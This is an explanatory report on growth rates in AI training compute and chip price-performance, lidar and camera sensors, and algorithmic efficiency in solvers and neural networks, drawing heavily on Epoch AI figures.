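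By itself, performance per dollar looks much like Moore's law. It has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, and about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The recent figure comes from only twelve quarters of sales. Epoch AI found that average performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A curve fitted to all twelve quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, but the first and last quarters alone imply about 40 percent.

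These prices also depend on who is buying. Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make, while Nvidia's customers pay a large profit margin. At the end of 2025, a dollar's worth of Google's TPU v6e had about two and a half times the performance of the average dollar's worth of chips. Competition could therefore improve price-performance for a while without better chips.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 by how developers used the money. The table shows the shares from this analysis as Grunewald and Phenicie report them in *How AI Chips Are Made*.

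| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 16 months | 40 percent |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 20 months | 33 percent |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 24 months | 27 percent |

Together, the three rates account for growth of only 3.6 times a year, while training compute in the same data grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to models that lack data for one of the three numbers. The share of their peak speed that chips reach may also have risen, by about 10 percent a year, but only 22 models have data on this.

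The chips used to train AI have doubled in speed every two years, the rate of Moore's law. If developers had kept using the same number of chips for the same length of time, the computing used in training would have grown at that rate too. They exceeded that rate by spending money on more chips and longer training runs.

### Where faster chips come from

Chips have got faster mostly for reasons other than smaller transistors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down the causes of a thousandfold increase in the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs trained networks. Speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100.

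| Source | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | About 16 times |
| Instructions that do more work at once | About 12.5 times |
| Smaller transistors | About 2.5 times |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | About 2 times |

Shorter numbers help so much because the work of multiplying rises roughly with the square of the number of digits. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision because their results depend on sums of thousands of products, in which small errors mostly cancel.

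The gain from instructions comes from specialized circuits that do more work per instruction. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction, which is twenty times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiply-add. Nvidia's newer chips have circuits that multiply small matrices with one instruction. This spreads the same 30 picojoules over many multiplications and cuts the overhead to between 16 and 22 percent.

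The thousandfold gain is the most favorable comparison, because the H100's figure assumes 8-bit numbers and a network in which half the weights are zero. The H100 reaches about 1,000 trillion operations a second, 250 times the K20X, with 16-bit numbers and no zeros to skip, which is closer to how developers have usually trained models. It also uses about three times as much power as the K20X. Dally's breakdown probably understates how much smaller transistors contributed. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the K20X had about 7 billion, and Nvidia needed the extra ones to build the matrix circuits.

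Two of these sources, smaller number formats and lower instruction overhead, can run out. Common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025. Removing all the remaining instruction overhead would make chips at most about a fifth more efficient. Sparsity can add more, but only if networks still work with more of their weights set to zero. Smaller transistors can keep helping, but they have helped slowly since voltage stopped falling. Their gain of 2.5 times in ten years means a doubling every seven and a half years.

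Dally is more optimistic, Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog. He expects further gains from more efficient ways of representing numbers, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication. The case for memory is the most convincing, because fetching a 32-bit number from a chip's main memory takes 640 picojoules, more than a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Recent prices also support him. Epoch AI's measure of price-performance multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, so doubling the speed by halving the length doesn't raise the measure. It still rose 49 percent a year.

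Even shrinking transistors at a steady rate has taken growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year over roughly four decades. The estimate is rough because chip companies' researchers also work on things other than density, such as the matrix circuits. But it fits Moore's view that the law held because companies paid for it.

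### The best length for a training run

Longer runs have supplied a third of the growth, and they will probably be the first source to run out. A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can get more computing by starting earlier, but then has to start with older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the value of a run that lasts *T* years is proportional to

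*T* × e^(−*gT*)

which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and that algorithms improve about threefold. That makes *g* = ln(1.35 × 3), or 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years: 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months.

Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027. The 90 percent interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, doubling every six and a half months. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute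 scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.5.

### Power, memory and money

A leading AI chip uses about 1,000 watts. Epoch AI reports that computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about as much to electricity demand. By late 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Building a gigawatt site takes about two years.

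Single sites will struggle to keep up with the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running for 8.6 months at an average of a third of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, it could perform about 10²⁸ operations, roughly twenty times as many as were used to train Grok 4. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will pass that in mid-2027. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but an 8.6-month run starting then would perform only about a third of the operations needed to be on trend when it finished. Using numbers with fewer bits could close part of the gap, and developers would have to link sites to close the rest.

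Chip makers ran short of memory before they ran short of processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor that are the chip's most expensive component. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the processor, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand he had seen in 25 years. The three companies that produce nearly all high-bandwidth memory also make the memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and prices rose in those markets too.

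Demand also pushed up the price of computing. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year. The price-performance figures stop at the end of 2025 and use purchase prices, so they don't include this increase. Developers who rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, may have got less computing per dollar in the spring of 2026 than a few months earlier.

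Money is probably the firmest limit. In 2018 OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware and the largest training runs used machines worth less than $10 million. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI alone was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. That was almost 1 percent of world output, and it took most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies paying for it.

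The supply of new computing power is already growing more slowly than the amount used in training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, reach customers in large numbers. Other chip designers were still expanding quickly. The computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

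### Growth to 2030

Frontier developers' computing power can grow faster than the industry's for some years if they take a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies with a combined 20 percent share grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's total kept growing threefold, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

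A single training run has even more room to grow. Training Grok 4 would have taken all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 about a day, or 0.3 percent of a year, at a third of their peak speed. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the world's AI computing grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of a year's computing doubles annually and reaches about 10 percent in 2030. Devoting that much to one run would be extraordinary but physically possible. Epoch AI expects training compute, cost and data centre power to keep growing until 2030.

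Revenue was rising fast enough in 2026 to make this plausible for a few years. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Its spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. There is also reason to be cautious about predicting a stop, because an earlier warning was only partly right. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, concluded in 2022 that growth at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling rate was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right about that rate, but growth continued at fivefold a year.

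Once the leading developers have most of the chips, their computing can grow only as fast as the world's. If chips keep getting 1.49 times better per dollar each year, fourfold annual growth in computing requires spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. Spending would then go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's present output. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year instead, spending would reach about $5 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers the faster path feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

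If spending slowed, computing would still progress because companies would keep adding better chips every year, but forecasts would change a great deal. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases a thousandfold in a little over four years. With a constant budget and price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, the same increase takes seventeen years.

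## Cameras and laser range finders since 2005

The price of some sensors has fallen at about the pace of Moore's law, but their performance has improved much more slowly. The clearest case is lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Since 2007 the price of a lidar has halved about every two years, while its range has taken more than eight years to double. The number of pixels in cameras has grown quickly, but their ability to see in the dark has improved slowly.

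### Lidar from 2005 to 2026

In 2005 the usual lidar on a robot was a scanner from the German company SICK, which swept a single laser beam across a half-circle. It cost about $6,000 and was common on the vehicles in DARPA's desert races, according to Hizook's *SICK Laser Rangefinder LIDAR Disassembled*. The LMS 291 model made 75 sweeps a second and could detect a dark surface 30 metres away, according to Santa Clara Systems' *Mid Range Laser Scanner*. At one measurement per degree, that is about 13,600 points a second, all in one flat slice of the scene. (A dark surface here means one that reflects 10 percent of the light, roughly like asphalt. Makers also quote longer ranges for brighter targets, so ranges are only comparable at the same reflectivity.)

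Around 2007 the American company Velodyne mounted 64 lasers on a spinning head to scan a full circle. Its HDL-64E measured 1.3 million points a second and detected road surface at 50 metres, according to Hizook's *Velodyne HDL 64E Laser Rangefinder LIDAR Pseudo Disassembled*. IEEE Spectrum's *Velodyne to Build Lidar Megafactory* reports that Google originally paid $73,000 for each one. In 2014 Velodyne released the Puck, a much smaller model with 16 beams, according to LIDAR Magazine's *Velodyne Introduces 3D Real-time Lidar Puck At $7,999* (2014).

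The recent models come from Hesai, a Chinese company that sells mostly to carmakers. Its AT128 has a range of 200 metres on a dark surface and measures over 1.5 million points a second, according to TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the HesaiTech Li Auto X01 LiDAR AT-128 Automotive*. In late 2024 ThePrint reported that the next model, the ATX, would sell for under $200, half the AT128's price. The current ATX has a range of 230 metres and measures up to 3.84 million points a second, according to Hesai's *ATX* product page.

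| Lidar | Price | Points per second | Range on a dark surface | Points per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK LMS 291, about 2005 | $6,000 | 13,600 | 30 m | 2.3 |
| Velodyne HDL-64E, about 2007 | $73,000 | 1.3 million | 50 m | 18 |
| Velodyne Puck, 2014 | $7,999 | 300,000 | Not stated (over 100 m at best) | 38 |
| Hesai AT128, price in 2024 | About $400 | 1.5 million | 200 m | 3,800 |
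| Hesai ATX, 2026 | About $200 | 3.8 million | 230 m | 19,000 |

The yearly rates depend heavily on which of the early scanners one starts from.

| Quantity | From the SICK scanner, 2005 to 2026 | From the 64-beam Velodyne, 2007 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Falls 15 percent a year, halving every 4.3 years | Falls 27 percent a year, halving every 2.2 years |
| Points per second | Grows 31 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years | Grows 6 percent a year, doubling every 12 years |
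| Range on a dark surface | Grows 10 percent a year, doubling every 7 years | Grows 8 percent a year, doubling every 8.6 years |
| Points per second per dollar | Doubles every 19 months | Doubles every 23 months |

The bottom row shows that points per dollar doubled every 23 months on average, close to the two years of Moore's law. But growth was very uneven. Points per dollar only doubled between 2007 and 2014, then grew about 500-fold over the next twelve years, doubling every 16 months. A 2014 forecast that extended the trend of the previous seven years would have missed nearly all of the later growth.

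The comparison with the 64-beam unit also overstates the fall in price and understates the gain in detail. The ATX covers only a third of a full circle, so a car needs three, for about $600, to cover every direction. But it concentrates its points in a smaller area, and per square degree of view it measures about twelve times as many points a second as the HDL-64E did, a doubling every five and a half years.

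### Why the price fell

The HDL-64E contained dozens of separate lasers and detectors that workers had to align. Its design changed little for a decade. Velodyne's *HDL 64E White Paper* (2007) gives its rate as one million points a second, and the company's *HDL-64E High Definition LiDAR Sensor* (2018) gives about 1.3 million. The AT128 instead uses arrays of tiny lasers made on a wafer, much as chips are. According to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*, Hesai started in 2022 with a target of $500, could not get much below that with parts it bought, and then began making its own lasers, receivers and driver circuits.

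Higher production volume brought lidar prices down further. Hesai shipped about 502,000 lidars in 2024 and 1.62 million in 2025, and its product revenue per lidar shipped fell from 3,918 yuan to 1,841 yuan ($263) (Hesai, 2026). The lidar revenue and shipments in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026) give an average of about 1,340 yuan ($200) for the third quarter of 2026. Some of this drop comes from customers switching to a cheaper model. Still, Hesai's gross margin only slipped from 42.6 percent in 2024 to 41.8 percent in 2025, so it was not simply selling at a loss to win the market.

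Lidar became cheap when Chinese carmakers began ordering it in large numbers, and nobody could have predicted that timing from the chip trend. IEEE Spectrum reported that Velodyne expected to make a million lidars a year by 2018. Hesai (2025) says it was the first company to do so, in September 2025. The carmakers are also spending part of the saving on more sensors. Hesai expects each car that can drive itself under limited conditions to have three to six lidars, worth $500 to $1,000.

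### What it costs to double the range

A lidar sends out a pulse of light, the target scatters it in all directions, and the lens catches a small part of what comes back. For a matt surface that fills the beam, in clear air, the share of the light that returns is

share = *r* × *D*² / (4*R*²)

where *r* is the reflectivity of the surface, *D* the width of the lens and *R* the distance. Take a pulse of a trillion photons, a lens 25 millimetres wide and a dark surface. At the usual wavelength of 905 nanometres, that pulse carries 0.22 microjoules, roughly what eye-safety rules allow in a single narrow beam. The last column of the table adds fog in which a person can see about 200 metres. Such fog lets only 2 percent of the light through a 200-metre path, which is the round trip to a target 100 metres away.

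| Distance | Photons back, clear air | Photons back, fog |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 6,250 | 880 |
| 100 m | 1,560 | 31 |
| 200 m | 390 | Fewer than 1 |

In clear air, a laser range finder receives a quarter as much light from a target twice as far away. Engineers can compensate with a pulse four times as strong, as long as it remains safe for people's eyes, or with a lens twice as wide, which makes the sensor bulkier and harder to hide in a car. They can also add up several pulses per point, but the sensor then measures fewer points per second. For a target smaller than the beam, such as a distant pole or tyre, doubling the distance can reduce the light by a factor of up to sixteen. In fog, going from 100 to 200 metres reduces it by a factor of 200, and no affordable laser can make up for that.

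Better detectors have supplied much of the gain so far, but they have little room left to improve. The most sensitive, single-photon avalanche diodes, respond to individual photons, and Hesai (2026) has such a chip ready for production. Sony's 2021 automotive version registers 24 percent of the photons that reach it at 905 nanometres. A perfect detector would register about four times as many, enough to double the range once.

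Lasers at 1,550 nanometres are one way around the eye-safety limit, because the front of the eye absorbs their light before it reaches the retina. But silicon can't detect that light, so the detectors need a more expensive material, and the sensor loses much of the cost advantage that comes from the chip industry. Luminar, the best-known American maker of such lidars, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

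Points per second are easier to increase. Light takes 1.5 microseconds to travel 230 metres and back, so a single beam that waits for each echo can measure about 650,000 points a second. The ATX must have about six beams in the air at once to reach its maximum. Adding beams is relatively easy because chip makers are very good at putting many copies of a circuit side by side.

### Cameras

Image sensors are chips, so cameras should have benefited most from Moore's law, and they did by the crudest measure, pixel count. Nokia's N90, a leading camera phone of 2005, had 2 megapixels, and Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra of 2023 had 200. That is growth of 29 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years.

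Other measures give much slower rates. The makers of the Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with robot builders, have sold a camera module for $25 since 2013. It had 5 megapixels that year, 8 in 2016 and 12 in 2023, so pixels per dollar grew about 9 percent a year and doubled in a little under eight years, or about six years after adjusting for inflation. The price includes the lens and circuit board as well as the sensor, but robot builders have to pay for those parts too.

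The testing company DxOMark rates cameras' low-light performance by the highest sensitivity setting at which the picture stays acceptably clean. Canon's EOS 5D of 2005 scored 1,368, and Sony's A7 III of 2018, with a sensor of the same size, scored 3,730. That is an increase of 8 percent a year, or a doubling every nine years.

Sensitivity lags because a smaller transistor does the same job as a larger one, while a smaller pixel catches less light. Dividing a sensor into four times as many pixels leaves each with a quarter of the photons. Since the random variation in a count of *N* photons is about √*N*, each pixel becomes twice as noisy relative to its signal. Collecting more light requires a larger sensor and lens, which cost more. Good sensors already record over half the light that reaches them in the colours they are tuned to, so a perfect sensor would record less than twice as much.

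Diffraction limits the useful number of pixels. Light spreads as it passes through a round opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. The disc's width is 2.44 times the wavelength times the f-number, the ratio of the lens's focal length to its opening. For green light and the Galaxy's f/1.7 lens, the disc is 2.3 micrometres wide, almost four times the width of the phone's 0.6-micrometre pixels. By default, the phone merges groups of 16 pixels and saves a picture of about 12 megapixels.

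The same physics applies to aircraft. The Pentagon's planners expected cameras to record facial features from 4 nautical miles away. At that distance, a camera needs a lens at least 50 centimetres wide to distinguish details a centimetre apart, however powerful its processor.

Software can improve the images from a weak sensor. Phones brighten night pictures by combining many short exposures, and combining 16 cuts the noise to a quarter. But at 30 images a second, capturing 16 takes about half a second, and a car at motorway speed travels 16 metres in that time. The method therefore works much better for still scenes than for moving ones, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb.

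### Converters between sensor and processor

Every sensor also needs an analogue-to-digital converter, the circuit that turns a voltage into a number. Boris Murmann, an electrical engineer, keeps a survey of the converters that researchers have presented at the main chip conferences since 1997. The usual measure of their efficiency is

energy per step = power / (2^bits × 2 × bandwidth)

which is the energy for each sample divided by the number of levels the converter can distinguish. Murmann estimated in 2008 that the energy per conversion had been halving about every two years. The best designs kept improving for some time: in 2010 only one in the survey used less than 10 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per step, and by 2015 there were 15.

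The energy efficiency of the typical analog-to-digital converter has nearly stopped improving. Kanemoto (2025), in *Slowdown in the Energy Efficiency of Analog-to-Digital Converters*, plotted yearly medians from conference papers up to 2025 and found steady gains until about 2010, slower gains until 2020 and signs of saturation since. These medians are an imperfect guide, because researchers may have turned to faster converters rather than more efficient ones. But the slowdown has a convincing physical explanation. Heat makes the voltage in any circuit jitter, and this noise doesn't shrink with the transistors. Lower supply voltages, which saved so much power in processors, reduce the signal but not the noise. Once noise sets the limit, each extra bit of precision takes about four times the energy.

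This hardly matters for a car. The ATX samples its returning signals 24.6 billion times a second, according to SMM's *Hesai Technology launches ATX ultra-wide-angle long-range LiDAR*. At 8 bits and 10 femtojoules per step, those conversions would take 0.06 watts. Even at ten times that energy, they would take a small part of the sensor's 8 watts. Conversion energy matters far more in tiny battery-powered sensors. For these, Kanemoto takes fewer samples, at random moments, and has a larger computer reconstruct the signal. His first wireless brain-wave recorder built this way used 72 percent less power than one with regular sampling, though the reconstruction is approximate.

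### More data than a vehicle can send or process

Cheap sensors can produce more data than a mobile connection can upload. A car with eight 5-megapixel cameras, each taking 30 images a second at 12 bits per pixel, generates 14.4 gigabits a second. A mobile connection that uploads 20 megabits a second can carry about 1/700 of that. Even if the video were compressed by a factor of 100, it would need about seven such connections, so the car has to interpret the images itself.

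Lidar data is more compact than camera data. Velodyne sent the HDL-64E's points over a 100-megabit cable, and the ATX's 3.84 million points a second would just fit through the same cable at three bytes each. The data is compact because the sensor processes its samples before sending the results. The ATX takes about 6,400 samples for every point it reports and turns them into distances on 256 small internal processing cores, so sensors like it gain directly from smaller transistors.

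Processing the camera images on board is also demanding. AlexNet, the image recognition network of 2012, needs about 30,000 operations per pixel. Running it on every pixel from the eight cameras would take 36 trillion operations a second. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, would take about 190 trillion. Nvidia's Orin, a widely used car computer, has a peak of 254 trillion, and programs rarely get near the peak. Engineers therefore shrink the images or examine only parts of them closely, which discards detail the cameras captured.

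Around 2010, the American surveillance camera ARGUS-IS produced far more data than its radio link could carry. It combined 368 image sensors of the kind made for mobile phones into a single 1.8-gigapixel camera that could watch a small city from an aircraft. At 12 images a second and 8 bits per pixel, it produced about 170 gigabits a second, while the link carried 274 megabits a second. Operators on the ground therefore chose up to 65 small windows to watch as live video, which together covered about 1 percent of the picture. Phone makers had paid to develop the sensors, but military radio links had no comparable market to fund their development.

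The imbalance has grown since then, at least for lidar. Points per dollar have risen about 500-fold since 2014. If the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every two and a half years, it has risen about 28-fold over the same twelve years. A buyer who splits a budget between the two as before now gets about one-eighteenth as much computing per point.

### Can software replace lidar?

Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand". His argument in 2019 was partly about cost, which was a strong argument then but is much weaker with lidar at $200 per unit. He also argues that people drive with their eyes, so a good enough program should be able to drive with cameras. In August 2025 he added that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to use when they disagree.

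The trade-off in that last objection is real. Suppose a camera system and a lidar make independent errors, each missing one obstacle in 1,000 and giving one false alarm every 10,000 kilometres. If the car brakes whenever either one detects something, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes for nothing twice as often as with one sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms nearly vanish but it misses almost two obstacles in 1,000. Neither rule is good enough, so engineers weight each sensor by its reliability in the current conditions. The extra sensor can still help a great deal if the same conditions don't blind both. Darkness blinds only the cameras, but thick fog degrades both sensors, as the photon counts above suggest.

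Cameras are also worse at measuring distance. Two cameras 30 centimetres apart can measure the distance to an object by comparing where it appears in each image. If each has 2,900 pixels across a 50-degree view and the software can match the images to a quarter of a pixel, the error is about 0.6 metres at 50 metres, 2.5 metres at 100 and 10 metres at 200. Better matching software reduces the error at every distance, but it still grows with the square of the distance. The HDL-64E was accurate to 2 centimetres. Musk's supporters can fairly reply that a driver never knows a lorry's distance to within 2 centimetres either, and that recognizing the lorry is harder.

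Road tests in 2025 gave mixed evidence on whether cars need lidar. In March the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot and a lidar-equipped Lexus at a child-sized dummy and other obstacles. The Lexus stopped in all six tests. The Tesla failed in thick fog, in heavy spray and at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. Critics pointed out that he had used Tesla's basic driver assistance rather than its most advanced software, and the lidar's maker had supplied the Lexus. In July the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested 36 cars on staged hazards. The two Teslas avoided a crash in five of the six motorway scenarios, the best result, ahead of many cars with lidar. A handful of runs can't establish a ranking, but the result shows that lidar is little use to a car whose software handles the situation badly.

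Some carmakers have dropped lidar while others have adopted it. Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, dropped it from its newer models, and Volvo removed it from the 2026 version of its large electric SUV after supply problems. Rivian, an American maker that had relied on cameras and radar, announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar. By early 2026 Hesai had lidar orders for over 160 car models from 40 brands, including China's ten largest carmakers. Those orders show that many companies think the sensor is worth $200, but they are much weaker evidence of how many crashes it prevents.

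In January 2026, Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin without a safety monitor in the car, so cameras alone can be enough for a limited service in a sunny city. Robotaxis with lidar have driven far more without anyone at the wheel, but their operators also use detailed maps and different software, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the lidar.

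## How fast software improves: solvers, image recognition and language models

Better software has sometimes yielded gains as large as those from faster chips, but software does not improve at one common rate. Between 2001 and 2020, new software made one kind of planning problem about 50 times faster to solve, and a closely related kind only nine times faster. In a broad survey of computer science problems, about half had seen almost no improvement. Language models have improved much faster, several-fold a year by most estimates, though part of that gain seems to appear only in larger models.

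### What it means for software to double

A chip has the same number of transistors whatever it runs. A program has no such number, and one can only say how much better it is at something. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency:

gain = computing the old method needs / computing the new method needs

Both methods have to reach the same result on the same task, and the gain can vary enormously with the task. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits a signal into its frequencies. For *n* measurements, the direct method takes about *n*² steps and the fast one about *n* × log₂ *n*. With 1,000 measurements that is a 100-fold gain, equal to 13 years of Moore's law. With a million it is 50,000-fold, or 31 years, and with a billion it is 33-million-fold, or 50 years. A claim that software speed doubles every so many months is therefore meaningful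 only for a specified task, task size and quality of result.

Researchers also have to separate software improvements from the effect of faster computers. The cleanest way is to run old and new programs on both old and new machines.

### Old programs on new machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested six satisfiability (SAT) solvers using two computers, a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a 3-gigahertz server from 2019. A SAT problem asks whether any combination of true-or-false choices meets a long list of conditions, and chip designers use SAT solvers to look for errors in circuits. The solvers were given the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each.

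| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved 53 problems on the old computer. New hardware alone raised that by 27, to 80, and new software alone helped slightly more, raising it by 41, to 94. The new solvers on the new computer solved 191, a gain of 138, which is 70 more than the two separate gains combined.

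Twenty years of faster chips let Grasp solve only three more problems. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of a SAT problem, so a solver that searches inefficiently soon gets stuck on any computer. The new solvers depend on hardware too. MapleSat won the 2019 contest for SAT solvers but did worst of the three new ones on the old computer, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

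Software's narrow win depends on how the comparison is made. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in a group finishes it, new software on the old computer and old software on the new one tie at 124 problems. The study also used only single-core programs, because the old computer had only one core. That left out most of what chip makers added after clock speeds stopped rising.

In 2022 Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared the speed of solvers from around 2001 with that of solvers from 2020, which gives a growth rate that a count of solved problems can't. They tested linear programming, which finds the best values for many quantities under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from warehouses. They also tested integer programming, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers because, for example, a company can't send half a lorry.

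| Source of the gain | Speed-up, 2001 to 2020 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computers | About 20 times | 4.4 years |
| Better linear programming software | About 9 times | 6 years |
| Better integer programming software | About 50 times | 3.4 years |
| Both, linear programming | About 180 times | 2.5 years |
| Both, integer programming | About 1,000 times | 1.9 years |

Only integer programming kept up with Moore's law, and it needed both faster hardware and better software to do so. Speed-ups varied widely around the averages, and Koch's team warned that the averages understate the progress in software. Modern solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time, but the averages leave these problems out because their speed-up can't be calculated.

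Other accounts of the same field give far higher numbers. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes advisers to the US president who wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. Their main example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Software made the solution 43,000 times faster, and hardware made it another 1,000 times faster. Because that is a single problem picked with hindsight, Hernandez and Brown (2020) give better evidence in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, with a set of 1,892 integer programming problems on which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years.

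Much of the gap between 13 months and Koch's 3.4 years comes from the choice of period. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one release of a commercial solver that was almost ten times as fast as the previous version because its developers had put a backlog of mathematical theory to use. That release came out before 2001 and accounted for more than three doublings, a gain the developers could not repeat once they had worked through the backlog.

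### Half of all algorithms barely improve

AI Impacts points out that people study integer programming partly because it has improved so much. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) avoided this selection bias by surveying 113 families of algorithms. About half had improved little or not at all. Between 30 and 43 percent, depending on problem size, had improved at least as much as hardware had under Moore's law, and 14 percent had improved dramatically. These figures come from formulas for the number of steps an algorithm takes, so they leave out gains from programming the same algorithm better.

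Some of the stagnation is permanent. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), about half the problems in a similar collection already have a method that is as good as possible for large inputs, apart from a constant factor. For example, sorting a list by comparing its items takes at least roughly *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons, and John von Neumann's merge sort reached that limit in 1945. Further progress on such problems has to come from faster computers or accepting an approximate answer.

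Grace (2013) examined SAT solvers, board games, physics simulations, factoring, integer programming and machine learning in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She found that gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. If hardware performance doubles every two years, the combined performance doubles every 12 to 16 months. For SAT solvers, the measured rate of progress depended heavily on the choice of problems. Solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, but much faster in surveys that chose their problems afterwards.

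### Image recognition

Neural networks need a slightly different test because most of the computing goes into training them. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computing it takes to train a network to recognize ImageNet photographs as well as AlexNet did in 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have predicted an 11-fold gain over the same period. If the price-performance of AI chips doubled every two and a half years, it rose about sevenfold in those seven years, and the two gains together made matching AlexNet roughly 300 times cheaper, mostly because of software.

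The rate also depends on the target. For translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, a doubling about every six months. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and found that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months for that estimate, which includes the 16-month figure.

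Measuring from AlexNet's accuracy also leaves out the new achievements that better software made possible, because it shows only how cheaply a developer can repeat an old one. In 2012, developers could not have built AlexNet's successors with any amount of money if nobody knew how to train them.

### Language models, from 3 to 60 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the estimate that most forecasts use. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3.

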